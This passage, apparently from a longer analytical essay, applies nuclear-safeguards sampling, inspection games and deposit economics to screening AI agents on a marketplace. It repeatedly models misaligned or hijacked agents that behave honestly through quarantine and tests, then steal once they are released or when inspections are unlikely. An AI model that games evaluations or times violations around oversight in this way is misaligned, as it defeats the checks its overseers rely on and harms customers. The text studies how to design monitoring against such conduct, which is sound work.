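| 20 | 7 | 22 | 28 |

Inspecting a fixed number of actions per agent gives less protection as the agent takes more actions. About 60 inspections can detect a 5% infestation in a shipment of 10,000 items, but they would have only about a 6% chance of finding any of ten false refunds among 10,000. To have a 95% chance of detecting those refunds, a $300 loss, the marketplace would need 2,589 inspections.

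The formula slightly overstates the sample size. Each false refund outside the sample leaves fewer uninspected places for the others, so they are slightly more likely to be inspected. Krieger and Burr (2016), in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, prove that the formula never gives too few inspections, and gives at most three too many if the accepted chance of missing is 5% or more. For the ten false refunds, the exact answer is 51. The error matters most when samples are tiny: if 95 of 100 items are false, one inspection is enough for 95% confidence, but the formula gives four. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, shows that other approximations, used in nuclear audits, can give samples that are too small.

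### Small actions and large ones

An agent that does several kinds of work can steal from any of them. IAEA (1982), an older manual of the agency's statistical methods, addresses this by sorting items into groups of similar size and calculating a sample for each group as if the whole missing amount came from that group. The table shows the sample sizes this method gives for an agent in the marketplace, where the smallest loss that matters is $10,000 and the accepted chance of missing it is 5%.

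| Type of action | Actions in a month | Violations needed to steal $10,000 | Inspections | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds of $30 | 1,000 | 334 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Payments of $1,000 | 100 | 10 | 26 | 26% |
| Payments of $10,000 | 20 | 1 | 19 | 95% |

This comes to 54 inspections. If the marketplace instead drew 54 actions at random from all 1,120, it would have a less than 5% chance of catching a single diverted $10,000 payment.

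Splitting the theft doesn't help the agent. Suppose it takes half of the $10,000 through five false payments of $1,000 and the rest through 167 false refunds. The inspectors will miss each group about 22% of the time, but they will miss both only about 5% of the time. The IAEA manual proves that this holds however the thief divides the amount, as long as a finding in any group counts as detection. An operator also gains nothing by spreading its thefts over many agents if the marketplace treats a finding against one of them as a finding against the operator.

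The manual also compares these sample sizes with those from a game in which the thief chooses the items whose theft is hardest to detect and the inspector chooses the sample that best counters this. The two methods give almost the same answer. For a group of 12,000 containers of uranium, the formula gives 470 inspections and the game gives 479. The simple formula therefore allows for a thief who chooses carefully where to steal.

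This calculation assumes that the items in a group are equal in size. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) notes that this is generally untrue to some extent, and adjusts the samples to allow for it. If the marketplace's refunds average $30 but 60 of them are for $200, a thief can take $10,000 with 50 false refunds instead of 334. Nine inspections would then catch the thief only about 36% of the time. The marketplace could easily fix this by putting the $200 refunds in a separate group and inspecting four of them.

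### Checks that miss violations

The formula so far assumes that inspectors recognise every false refund they examine. If they notice only a share s of the violations, it becomes

n = (N ÷ s) × (1 − β^(1/D)).

When inspectors notice only half of violations, the marketplace needs 104 inspections instead of 52 to detect at least one of ten false refunds among 200. If only five are false, it needs 181. If four are false, even inspecting all 200 is not enough, because the inspectors would miss all four about 6% of the time. If only one is false, they would miss it half the time.

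This calculation assumes that inspectors have an independent one-in-two chance of noticing each false refund. But they might notice half of violations because they always detect clumsy fake photographs of broken crockery and never detect good ones. An agent with good photographs would then pass every inspection, so more inspections would not help and the marketplace would need a better check.

More precise measurements cost more, so nuclear inspectors make fewer of them. They use rough measurements to find items that are mostly empty, finer ones to find items with some material missing, and the most precise to find items missing only a little. In one of Geist's examples, with 200 items and a 50% target, the inspectors make six rough measurements, three finer ones and one of the most precise. One is enough because a thief who takes only a little from each item has to falsify many items.

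The marketplace could use software to check cheaply that refunds match real orders, and call a few customers to ask how much they received. The calls would expose an agent that adds $3 to honest refunds and sends the extra money to an accomplice. To steal $300 this way, the agent would have to falsify 100 of its 200 refunds, so six calls would have at least a 95% chance of finding one.

### False alarms among thousands of honest agents

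According to the IAEA glossary, inspectors generally keep the false-alarm probability of a statistical test low, for example at 1%, to limit the false leads they have to investigate. On a platform, a 1% rate for each inspection would still lead to many false accusations. An honest agent that goes through 52 inspections has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm.

Suppose that 9,900 of the marketplace's 10,000 agents are honest and the other 100 each make ten false refunds. If the marketplace suspends an agent after one alarm, it will catch about 95 of the dishonest agents but also suspend about 4,000 honest ones, so only about 2% of the suspended agents will be dishonest.

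It could wait for two alarms before suspending an agent. But it would then need nearly 80 inspections per agent to have a 95% chance of finding two of the ten false refunds, and it would still suspend about 1,850 honest agents. It would also be telling thieves that they can be caught once without being suspended.

It works better to have a second inspector re-examine every flagged refund. Suppose the second inspector confirms all the real thefts and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. The marketplace would then suspend only about 50 honest agents, but would need about 5,100 extra examinations. The number of honest agents suspended would be higher if the two inspectors tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a customer who changed address halfway through a complaint might look suspicious to both.

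### Violations that have not happened yet

The formula allows a state to choose which items to falsify, but it assumes the state has done so before the inspector draws the sample. Safeguards inspectors can rely on that assumption, but a platform running a trial cannot. If a state has removed plutonium from a store, the plutonium is still missing when the inspector arrives, and the dummy containers are still on the shelf.

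The IAEA manual describes a case in which inspectors verify a plant's 1,000 units of material at the start of a period, and someone then removes 100. The inspection finds nothing wrong because the removal hasn't happened yet. The loss shows up only at the end of the period, either as a gap in the accounts or, if the plant has falsified them, as a difference between the stock it reports and what inspectors measure.

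Sampling during quarantine, like verifying opening stock, cannot detect what happens later. If an agent handles all 200 of its trial refunds honestly but plans to steal afterwards, D is zero, and no sample of those refunds can contain a violation.

Extra inspections during quarantine therefore soon stop being useful. Suppose that 1% of arrivals are unsafe, and that half of these make ten false refunds during the trial while the other half wait. Ignoring false alarms, inspecting 52 of each agent's 200 refunds would reduce the unsafe share to about 0.53%, and inspecting all 200 would reduce it only to about 0.50%.

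### Sampling before and after admission

Suppose the marketplace can inspect 104 refunds per agent, split between the 200 made in quarantine and the 200 made in the month after admission. One thief makes ten false refunds, all in quarantine, while another makes all ten after admission.

| Inspections in quarantine | Inspections after admission | Chance of catching the early thief | Chance of catching the late thief |
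|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 0 | Over 99% | 0% |
| 80 | 24 | Over 99% | 72% |
| 52 | 52 | 95% | 95% |
| 0 | 104 | 0% | Over 99% |

A thieving agent that knows the inspection plan will steal in whichever month has fewer inspections, so splitting inspections evenly gives the best protection if thefts do equal harm in both months. But thefts after admission usually do more harm, because quarantine limits what an agent can do, whereas an admitted agent may be able to divert a $10,000 payment. The marketplace would have to catch that theft from a single violation. This is a reason to shift inspections towards the period after admission, and towards the largest payments within it.

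Some inspection during quarantine is still worthwhile, because it catches faulty and impatient agents while they can do little damage. After admission, by contrast, the inspector finds a theft only once the money has gone, and losses grow with every week before someone looks. (Where penalties can reach the operator, a much lower detection probability than 95% may be enough to deter the theft in the first place.)

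The marketplace must also keep agents from altering records before it inspects them. The IAEA glossary describes an arrangement in which nuclear fuel plants submit their operating data to a "mailbox" in near real time and inspectors visit at random, on short notice. Operators have therefore committed to their data before they learn of a visit. The marketplace could likewise require agents to file the order number, the photograph and a reason with every refund as they make it, and only afterwards choose which refunds to inspect. An agent that invented evidence would then have to do so for every false refund, including those never inspected.

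### How strict a test should be

A platform that suspects agents of faking good behaviour could also raise the standard for passing. In *Testing under Strategic Manipulation*, Qiu and Shan (2026) study how far to raise it when applicants can fake their attributes. In their model, faking lowers an applicant's payoff, more so for a bigger pretence, and passing raises it by a fixed amount. The tester wants to admit as many qualified applicants as possible without admitting any unqualified ones.

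When there is only one requirement, the marketplace can raise the threshold. Suppose it wants operators to have $5,000 in reserve to cover mistaken refunds, but can't tell an operator's own money from a short-term loan. If borrowing costs 10 cents per dollar and admission is worth $200, an operator will borrow up to $2,000 to get in. The marketplace should therefore ask to see $7,000. An operator with less than $5,000 of its own would have to borrow more than $2,000, which would cost more than admission is worth. An operator with exactly $5,000 can still pass, but the $200 it spends on the loan cancels out its gain from admission.

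With two requirements, applicants can also change their appearance between tests. Qiu and Shan cite European banks, which report one measure of financial strength every quarter and another every month. Some banks reduced their liquid assets just before the end of the quarter to improve the quarterly measure, then rebuilt them. The European Central Bank responded by raising requirements for selected banks.

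The best policy in the model is to give the tests in a fixed order that applicants know. Randomising the order makes the same tests harder for both qualified and unqualified applicants to pass. The tester admits more qualified applicants by keeping the order fixed and making the tests stricter than the real requirements. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because it adds to the burden on qualified applicants that need to adjust between them. If the tester can also communicate with applicants first, it can do better by steering each to one of two procedures, which in the model admits every qualified applicant and no unqualified ones.

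This doesn't count against random inspection, because every applicant in the model takes both tests and only their order is in question, whereas an inspector who samples refunds has to keep the agent from predicting which ones won't be checked. But when applicants really improve instead of pretending, as when operators build up reserves and keep them, Qiu and Shan find that, under a mild condition, a random and undisclosed order works best because it pushes applicants to meet both requirements at once.

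How much extra strictness is right depends on how far an unqualified applicant would go to pretend, so it should rise as admission becomes more valuable or faking becomes easier. Strictness is therefore useful for attributes that are expensive to fake, such as financial reserves. It helps much less with good conduct during a trial, because a patient thief's agent can behave honestly throughout and only has to delay its thefts. The marketplace also cannot demand a record better than flawless. It could add other requirements, such as answering every complaint within an hour, but the thief's agent would probably meet them, and some slower honest agents would not.

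## How long should quarantine last?

Sampling before release can't find a theft that a patient agent delays until after release. Quarantine could still help if the wait deterred thieves, or if it gave faulty agents time to fail while they could do little harm.

### A fixed and published wait

Suppose the marketplace keeps every new agent in quarantine for 30 days and says so in its terms. A thief knows the release date and waits for it. Waiting makes the prize less valuable to the thief only if the thief prefers to get money sooner. If it discounts the future by 1% a day, a prize on day 30 is worth 0.99^30, or about 74%, of the same prize today, so the quarantine removes about 26% of the prize's value.

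Few thieves would discount by even 1% a day, which means preferring $3 now to $100 in a year. At 5% a year, the 30-day quarantine would make the prize worth only 0.4% less to the thief. If the marketplace caps refunds at $50 during quarantine, a thief has little reason to steal before release. Even at 1% a day, the quarantine would have to last 528 days before a guaranteed $50 today was worth more than $10,000 on release.

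A hijacker has more reason to hurry, because the operator may notice the intrusion and shut the hijacker out. If the chance of that is 5% each day, a hijacker who takes over an agent on its first day has only a 21% chance of still controlling it on day 30. A fixed quarantine is therefore more useful against early hijackers than against operators who plan the theft themselves.

### Who finds waiting expensive

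Honest operators have to wait too. If an honest operator expects a steady income from access and also discounts by 1% a day, 30 days of exclusion removes the same 26% of what access is worth to it. A wait that removes the same share for everyone deters thieves no more than it deters honest operators. To separate them, a quarantine has to remove a larger share of what access is worth to unsafe agents than to safe ones.

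To see what this requires, let V be the value of access to an operator and c the cost of each day in quarantine. Leaving discounting aside, the operator will put up with at most V/c days. A quarantine of T days therefore keeps the safe operators and drives off the unsafe ones if

V/c for unsafe operators < T < V/c for safe operators.

| Operator | Value of access | Cost of a day in quarantine | Longest wait it will accept |
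|---|---|---|---|
| Honest seller that handles larger refunds by hand meanwhile | $400 | $2 | 200 days |
| Petty fraudster with a throwaway account | $20 | $1 | 20 days |
| Thief planning to divert one large payment | $10,000 | $1 | 10,000 days |

A 30-day quarantine drives off the petty fraudster but not the seller. The thief would wait 27 years, so any quarantine long enough to drive off the thief would drive off the seller too.

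Economists call a burden that sorts people in this way an ordeal. Chen and colleagues connect their tests to this idea because, in their model, more misaligned agents dislike having to behave well more strongly, so the burden falls mainly on the agents the evaluator wants to keep out. A thief's refund agent has no such burden, because it earns 30 cents for each honest refund like any other agent. The marketplace could create one by requiring a minimum number of refunds to real customers before release. An honest seller would make those refunds anyway, but a thief with no real business would have to build or buy one.

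### A quarantine of random length

Keeping the release date secret might stop a misaligned agent from behaving well only until then. Chen and colleagues study this idea for an agent that remembers every earlier test, unlike the agents with imperfect recall in their main results. The evaluator draws the number of tests at random. If the agent passes them all, it performs one real task that looks exactly like a test. The agent knows the probability of each number but not which one was drawn. As before, a misaligned agent gains R from a bad action in the real task and loses 1 from a good one.

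Their Proposition 4 shows that an evaluator that commits to such a scheme can get as close as it likes to its best possible outcome. If it wants to keep misaligned agents out, it can pick the number of tests at random from 0 to 99, with each number equally likely, and admit only agents with a clean record. Whichever task the agent chooses for its first violation, the chance at the outset that this will be the real one is 1 in 100. Waiting doesn't improve those odds, and it adds the risk that the real task will pass while the agent is still behaving well. A misaligned agent therefore does best to violate in its first task, which is a test 99 times out of 100.

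A different draw works better when the evaluator would gain from keeping misaligned agents that behave well nearly all the time. It makes each number of tests (R + 1)/R times as likely as the number before it. With R = 100, each step is a 1% increase, just enough to make waiting worthwhile for the agent. The agent behaves well until the last task that could be real, and violates there. If the draw has 100 possible results, the real task falls in that last position about 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 possible results, it does so 1% of the time, which is the lowest rate of violations that an agent with R = 100 will accept.

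The sceptics rely on Proposition 5, which shows that without commitment, tests are worthless against an agent that remembers them. The evaluator would be tempted to break its word from the start, because in the scheme with 0 to 99 tests, the draw is sometimes zero and the evaluator has to admit an agent untested. If half of arrivals are misaligned, an honest refund is worth $1 and a crooked one costs $30, this loses $14.50 on average. The evaluator would rather ignore the draw and run a test first. Agents that expect this put off their first violation by one task, and the evaluator faces the same temptation again.

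Removing the upper limit on the number of tests doesn't help. Chen and colleagues argue that a misaligned agent can always respond with a plan under which it is certain to commit a violation at some task, and an evaluator that foresees this won't admit the agent at that point. The evaluator therefore has only its initial beliefs to go on. If half of arrivals are misaligned, it refuses everyone and earns nothing, although perfect screening would earn 50 cents per arrival. If 1% are misaligned, it admits everyone and earns 69 cents per arrival, compared with 99 under perfect screening.

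The commitment is also harder to believe than the one that works on agents whose memory can be erased. With those agents, the evaluator has to promise, at most, to turn away some that would have been slightly profitable. If agents remember, it has to promise to admit some of them before learning anything about them. The marketplace could ask an outside auditor to make the draw, keep it sealed and order each release on the right day, but its managers would have to tolerate the occasional release on the first morning.

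A platform has a further difficulty because an admitted agent usually stays for more than one task. If quarantine in the marketplace lasts at most 100 tasks, an agent that has done 100 knows it is over. Without an upper limit the end is less clear, but a patient agent can still become confident. If each day has a 5% chance of being the last day of quarantine, the agent can be 95% sure after 60 days that it is out. If the $50 cap disappears on release, the agent knows immediately. A random length therefore deters a long-staying agent only if close observation can end without any visible change, and only while the agent thinks it might still be closely observed.

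### Ten days and two inspections

Inspectors usually can't examine a quarantined agent every day. In 1962, Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, studied how to spread a few arms control inspections over a longer period, and *Recursive Inspection Games* solves a more general version of the problem. An inspector has m inspections to use over n days. The agent plans a single theft, sees each inspection as it happens and knows how many are left. An inspection catches the theft only if both happen on the same day. The agent gains 1 if the theft succeeds and loses b if it fails.

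Let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i days out of n, and define

s(n, m) = C(n, 0) × b^m + C(n, 1) × b^(m − 1) + … + C(n, m).

While there are fewer inspections left than days, the inspector's best policy is to inspect today with probability

s(n − 1, m − 1) ÷ s(n, m),

and the agent's expected net gain is

C(n − 1, m) ÷ s(n, m).

With ten days, two inspections and a penalty equal to the prize, s(10, 2) is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 and s(9, 1) is 1 + 9 = 10. The inspector therefore inspects on the first day with probability 10/56, or about 18%. C(9, 2) is 36, so the agent can expect to gain 36/56 of the prize, or about 64%.

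These odds make the agent indifferent between stealing at once and waiting. If it steals on the first day, it loses 1 with probability 10/56 and gains 1 with probability 46/56, so its expected gain is 36/56. If it waits and the inspector inspects that day, one inspection is left for nine days, and the agent's expected gain rises to 8/10. If the inspector doesn't inspect, two inspections are left for nine days, and the expected gain falls to 28/46. Weighted by their probabilities, these gains add up to 8/56 + 28/56 = 36/56, the same as for stealing on the first day.

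| Days left | Chance of inspecting today with two inspections left | Agent's expected gain | Chance of inspecting today with one inspection left | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 64% of the prize | 9% | 82% of the prize |
| 8 | 22% | 57% | 11% | 78% |
| 5 | 31% | 38% | 17% | 67% |
| 3 | 43% | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | None | 33% | 33% |

The chance of an inspection rises with each day that passes without one, because the same number of inspections is spread over fewer days, and it drops after an inspection. On the second day, for example, the inspector inspects with probability 9/46 (about 20%) if it did not inspect on the first day, but only 1/10 if it did. An agent that behaved well during an inspection is in a better position than before, because the inspector has fewer inspections left.

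The inspector doesn't need to know whether it has already missed a theft. *Recursive Inspection Games* proves that the same inspection probabilities are best however many thefts the agent plans, as long as the penalty is always the same multiple of what is at stake. An agent willing to steal as often as it can should expect about 2.1 prizes over the ten days instead of 0.64.

The inspector could also choose both inspection dates at random on the first morning and keep them secret, since a clean inspection gives it no reason to change the odds it uses later. *Analysis Of A Discrete Time Critical Time Se-No Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2020) studies such a game, in which the inspector plans ahead and the other side decides as it goes along.

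### Inspections the agent can't see

In Dresher's game, raising the penalty reduces the agent's expected gain but never removes it. With a penalty nine times the prize, the agent still expects to gain a sixth of the prize, because it can wait to see whether the inspector uses up both inspections early. Avenhaus and Krieger confirm that no inspector strategy can fully deter the agent.

The result changes if the agent can't see the inspections and has to choose its day in advance. The inspector then picks two of the ten days at random, so each day has a 20% chance of an inspection. The agent's expected gain from a theft is 0.8 times the prize minus 0.2 times the penalty.

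| Penalty as a multiple of the prize | Expected gain if the agent sees inspections | Expected gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% of the prize | 60% of the prize |
| 3 | 43% | 20% |
| 9 | 17% | None, so it stays honest |

Secrecy makes little difference when the penalty is small, but once the penalty is more than four times the prize, hidden inspections deter the theft and visible ones still don't. The marketplace can hide its inspections fairly easily if it works from its own records and doesn't contact the operator until it has finished. If it asks the agent for an explanation each time, the agent knows when it has been inspected, as in Dresher's game.

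### Finding a theft before it is too late

An inspection that finds a theft after the money has gone may provide evidence but won't get the money back. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, because they want to detect diverted material before a state has had time to turn it into a weapon. Avenhaus and Krieger report that the International Atomic Energy Agency has set critical times for detection, ranging from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. In a game with a critical time, the inspector wins only by detecting the violation within that time. In Dresher's game, the critical time is one day.

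Avenhaus and Krieger use a night watchman in a museum to show how the critical time determines the number of inspections. The watchman's shift lasts 12 hours, and a burglar needs 15 minutes to remove a work of art, so the shift contains 48 chances to steal. If the burglar can't observe the rounds and the penalty is three times the gain, the watchman has to cover a quarter of those chances by making 12 rounds a night at random times. If the burglar needed only five minutes, the watchman would have to make 36 rounds.

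A marketplace that can reverse a payment for three days has time to detect a fraudulent one and undo it. Theft of customer data leaves almost no time to intervene, because the thief can copy the data in seconds and nobody can get it back. Even daily inspection would come too late, so the marketplace would have to restrict access to the data beforehand.

Often there is no deadline, and the harm grows each day. Avenhaus and Krieger also analyse games in which the violator tries to maximise the time between the start of a violation and its detection. Suppose the marketplace checks an agent's accounts thoroughly at the end of every 30-day month and can make one inspection in between. If the agent can see inspections, the best date is day 15, and the marketplace loses nothing by announcing it. An agent then has 15 days until the next check, whether it starts stealing on the first day or just after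 the inspection.

If the agent can't see the inspection, the marketplace can reduce the average to about 11 days (30 divided by e, which is about 2.718) by choosing the date at random. The inspection should fall in the first 19 days, with later days in that range more likely. The last 11 days don't need an inspection, because a theft that starts then can't run longer than 11 days.

Hiding an inspection from the agent helps less when inspectors miss things. If the mid-month inspection detects only half of the thefts in progress, thefts last about 18 days on average when the agent can't see the inspection and 20 days when it can. More inspections help in either case. Four visible inspections that never miss a theft, held every six days, would reduce the average to six days.

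Avenhaus is surprised that the inspector's best plan changes so completely, from a fixed date to a random one, depending on what the other side can observe. The marketplace should therefore publish its inspection dates only if agents would notice the inspections anyway.

### A short quarantine followed by random inspection

Each extra day of quarantine delays every safe agent, so it has to expose enough unsafe ones to be worth the cost. Suppose 10,000 agents arrive, of which 9,900 are safe, 80 are faulty and 20 belong to patient thieves. If quarantine costs honest operators $2 a day for each safe agent, it costs them $19,800 a day in total. Inspectors examine everything the agents do in quarantine, and each day they have a 20% chance of exposing any given faulty agent they haven't yet found. Exposing a faulty agent in quarantine rather than after release saves $5,000.

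The first day exposes 16 faulty agents and saves $80,000. By the seventh day, only about 21 faulty agents remain, and that day's inspections save about $21,000. The eighth day would save about $17,000, which is less than another day's delay costs, so quarantine should last seven days. If each faulty agent did twice as much harm, it should last ten. The right length depends mainly on how quickly faults appear. The thieves' patience hardly affects it, because an extra day exposes none of them and only postpones their thefts.

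A much longer quarantine can increase the share of arriving agents that are unsafe. A 90-day delay would cost each honest operator $180. If access is worth less than that to a third of them, those operators will take their agents elsewhere, while the thieves will stay. The unsafe share would then rise from 1% to about 1.5% before any screening. The delay also burdens operators more if they replace their agents often. An agent meant to be used for only six months would spend half that time in quarantine.

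The marketplace could instead release agents after seven days and keep inspecting a random 5% of their refunds for as long as they stay. The table compares the two plans over an agent's first year, assuming that the agent makes ten $30 refunds a day and that inspection catches half of the crooked refunds examined.

| | 90 days of quarantine, then no inspections | 7 days of quarantine, then 5% at random |
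|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay to an honest operator | $180 | $14 |
| Inspections per agent in the first year | 900 | About 250 |
| Faulty agents, out of 80, that pass through quarantine | None | About 17 |
| Average theft before an inspection catches an agent that steals every refund after release | No inspection catches it | $1,170 |

The short quarantine needs fewer inspections, because examining everything for three months takes more work than examining one refund in 20 for the rest of the year, but it is worse at catching faulty agents. At a 5% inspection rate, a fault that full inspection would find within about a week takes about three months to find. The marketplace could reduce the gap by inspecting more often in the first weeks after release, then gradually reducing the rate to a fixed minimum.

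Suppose an outsider hijacks an agent on day 200, after its release, and sends every refund to an accomplice. The agent was honest throughout its quarantine, so the marketplace would have learned no more about this theft from a 90-day quarantine than from a 7-day one. Without later inspections, the hijacker could take $300 a day until a customer or the operator complained. If inspectors check a random 5% of refunds, each fraudulent refund has a 2.5% chance of being detected, and they catch the hijacker after about four days on average.

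The marketplace has to spread these inspections through the month to catch the hijacker that quickly. If it instead examined 15 of the month's 300 refunds on the last day, it would do the same amount of work, but a hijacker who took over at a random time would already have taken $4,500 on average.

For payments of $10,000, a 5% rate would be far too low, since a thieving agent could divert an average of 39 before an inspection caught it. The marketplace could delay the payment instead of the agent, by holding any large payment to a new recipient for three days and having someone check it before the money leaves. The hold would apply both to new agents and to agents hijacked after they arrived. New suppliers would wait three days for their first large payment, but customers with broken crockery wouldn't have to wait.

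## Can penalties reach those responsible?

Holding a large payment for three days can stop a theft without punishing anyone. Most of the marketplace's other defences deter theft only if someone loses something when inspectors find it, so it matters who that is. If inspectors discover that a small seller's refund agent has sent $1,500 to an accomplice, the agent may be misaligned, the seller may have told it to steal, or an outsider may have hijacked it. The refund records could look the same in all three cases, and the marketplace can act only against the account it knows.

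### Who loses when inspectors find a theft

The marketplace could exclude the agent, keep a deposit that the seller paid on entry, make the seller pay for the damage, or exclude every agent that runs on the same model.

| Penalty | Misaligned agent | Dishonest operator | Honest operator of a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the agent | Deters it only if it values staying | Weak if the operator can return under a new name | Gives it a reason to guard the agent |
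| Keep a deposit | No direct effect | Deters theft if the deposit is large enough | Encourages precautions, up to the size of the deposit |
| Make the operator pay | No direct effect | Deters theft if the marketplace can find the operator and the operator has money | Encourages precautions, up to what the operator owns |
| Exclude every agent on the same model | May deter an agent that cares what its copies can do | Weak, because the operator can switch models | Gives it little reason to take care, and hurts other operators |

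None of these penalties deters the hijacker, who loses access to the agent but no money. Penalizing the seller is still somewhat useful, because the seller can secure the account, narrow the agent's permissions and read the receipts.

A misaligned agent has no money to lose, so a financial penalty affects it only if its operator replaces agents that cost too much. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could instead post "compute bonds", deposits of processor time that they forfeit if they break a contract. That might influence an agent that wanted computing power for its own ends. But a platform can't assume that a stranger's agent wants this, and the operator would probably be paying for the processor time.

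### Fewer inspections and heavier fines

If penalties reach the right party, a platform can save money by inspecting less and punishing more heavily. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of the 1968 essay that Agarwal and colleagues drew on, counts society's loss from crime as the harm done plus the cost of catching and punishing offenders. Because catching offenders uses up resources while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another, a society can cut its costs by catching fewer offenders and fining them more heavily.

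The table shows this trade-off for the diversion of a $10,000 payment, when an inspection costs $100 and finds half of the diversions examined.

| Detection probability | Penalty at which diversion breaks even | Average cost of inspection per payment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $40,000 | $40 |
| 1% | $990,000 | $2 |
| 0.1% | $9,990,000 | $0.20 |

In Becker's basic model, the best policy would be to keep moving down this table indefinitely if offenders disliked risk or were indifferent to it. He gives several reasons to stop. Evidence from American crime figures suggested that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, which in his model means that they like risk. Juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, and a marketplace manager might similarly hesitate to take $990,000 from a seller over one suspicious payment. Finally,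 fines alone aren't enough when the harm exceeds what the offender owns, and a platform, unlike a court, can't add a prison sentence.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Similarly, a seller who diverts $10,000 and has only $8,000 of their own can lose at most $18,000, whether the official penalty is $40,000 or $990,000. To deter this seller, the marketplace would have to detect more than 10,000 ÷ 18,000, or about 56%, of diversions. Inspectors who notice only half of the diversions they examine can't reach that rate even if they inspect every payment.

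Limited assets also weaken an honest seller's reason to protect its agent. Suppose better security costs $450 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a hijacking from 10% to 2%. A hijacking does $30,000 of damage, so the security prevents $2,400 of expected damage a year. But if the seller has only $5,000 and is liable regardless of the precautions it took, the security reduces its expected liability by only $400 a year, so the seller won't buy it.

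The seller would buy the security under a negligence rule, which excuses anyone who has taken proper care. Buying it would then remove the whole expected payment of $500 a year, instead of four-fifths of it. Shavell finds that limited assets generally weaken incentives less under negligence than under strict liability, where the injurer pays regardless of care. But a negligence rule is difficult for the marketplace because a dishonest seller could buy the security, steal, and blame a hijacker.

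### Coming back under a new name

Exclusion is a weak penalty if the excluded party can open another account. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study this with a game in which players meet in random pairs. Each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates, but two cooperators each do better than two cheaters. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, and anyone can take a new name for free.

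If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had recently cheated. If players can take new names for free, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so newcomers can't expect full trust. Players can still sustain a good deal of cooperation by putting newcomers at a disadvantage. When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. An established player who cheats at any other time loses that standing and is treated as a newcomer again.

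These dues fall on honest newcomers too. If 10% of players leave and are replaced each round, the average payoff is about 5% lower than under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better. An old name has to be worth enough more than a new one that nobody gains by cheating and returning under a new name. Players could instead trust every newcomer and punish everyone whenever anyone cheats, but a single mistake would then end cooperation.

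Quarantine is one way to charge dues, but the marketplace's seven-day wait costs far too little to stop a returning thief. An honest operator loses $14 by waiting and a thief perhaps $7, while an agent that steals every $30 refund takes $1,170 on average before random inspection catches it. Quarantine is also wasteful because nobody gains from the delay. Friedman and Resnick find that slow starts are less efficient than dues that newcomers pay to established players.

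Another proposal is a name that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary would check the person's identity, then certify the name without seeing it, somewhat like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature copies onto the document. A seller could then stay anonymous but could not start again under a new name. On a platform, the rule would have to apply to operators, because an operator can create new agents at any time.

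### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose each theft brings g and the marketplace detects it with probability D. A thief that keeps stealing until inspectors catch it gets away with (1 − D) ÷ D thefts on average. Returning is unprofitable if

entry cost + forfeited deposit > g × (1 − D) ÷ D.

For $30 refunds and a 2.5% chance of detection, the right-hand side is $1,170. For $10,000 payments and a 20% chance of detection, it is $40,000. These are the same break-even points as for a single theft, and they apply each time the thief comes back.

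A non-refundable entry fee of $1,170 would discourage a thief from opening an account just to steal. But it would not deter an honest seller who is about to close the business and could steal before leaving, because that seller has already paid the fee. A deposit would still deter the seller if the marketplace kept it until inspectors had finished with the last refunds. A seller who stays honest also gets the deposit back, and so loses only the use of the money in the meantime. Friedman and Resnick point out that a deposit needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. That is a problem for a loose online community, but a marketplace already has such an authority.

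Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, consider a deposit that grows with the money an agent handles. Their simplest calculation compares one theft with one period of honest work. Let v be the money entrusted to the agent, t the share it could steal, f its fee as a share of v, r the cost of re-entering afterwards, and a the cost of tying up a dollar. Honest work pays at least as well as stealing if the deposit, as a share of v, is at least

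(t − f − r/v) ÷ (1 − a).

An agent might handle $10,000, be able to steal 80% of it, earn 2% for honest work and have to pay $500 to re-enter. If each dollar tied up costs a cent, it would need a deposit of about $7,400 to deter theft. If it handled $100,000 on the same terms, the deposit would be about $78,000. The calculation leaves out future business, which makes honesty more attractive. It also assumes that a thief always loses the deposit, so a marketplace that misses most thefts would need to ask for more.

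A good reputation doesn't remove the need for a deposit. It gives an agent more future business to lose, but it also attracts more money that the agent could steal. Gatta and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the second effect is stronger, so the temptation to steal grows as the agent becomes more trusted. A marketplace that never raises an agent's initial deposit would then have the least protection against the agents it trusts most. Gatta and colleagues also find that, other things equal, misconduct is more attractive if a caught agent can keep its old name with a lower score than if it has to start again, because starting again erases more of its record.

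### Small honest sellers

A $1,170 deposit is trivial for a large company but not for a seller whose agent handles one refund a day. At 30 cents each, those refunds earn the seller about $110 a year. If the seller has to borrow the deposit at 20%, the interest is $234 a year, and the seller would do better to handle refunds by hand. Friedman and Resnick describe the same problem with entry fees: a fee large enough to deter wealthy players shuts out poorer ones, and may still not deter the wealthiest.

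The marketplace could ask for a smaller deposit from sellers that accept lower limits or more inspections.

| Terms for a seller with one refund a day | Deposit | Yearly cost of borrowing it | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $30, 5% inspected | $1,170 | $234 | 18 |
| Refunds up to $10, 5% inspected | $390 | $78 | 18 |
| Refunds up to $30, 25% inspected | $210 | $42 | 91 |
| Refunds up to $30, 50% inspected | $90 | $18 | 183 |

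In the last two rows, the marketplace bears the expense instead of the seller, which it might reasonably accept for a seller with few refunds. It could also build up the deposit by withholding part of the seller's sales revenue, so that the seller didn't need to borrow, while a thief with no real sales would have to pay the deposit in cash.

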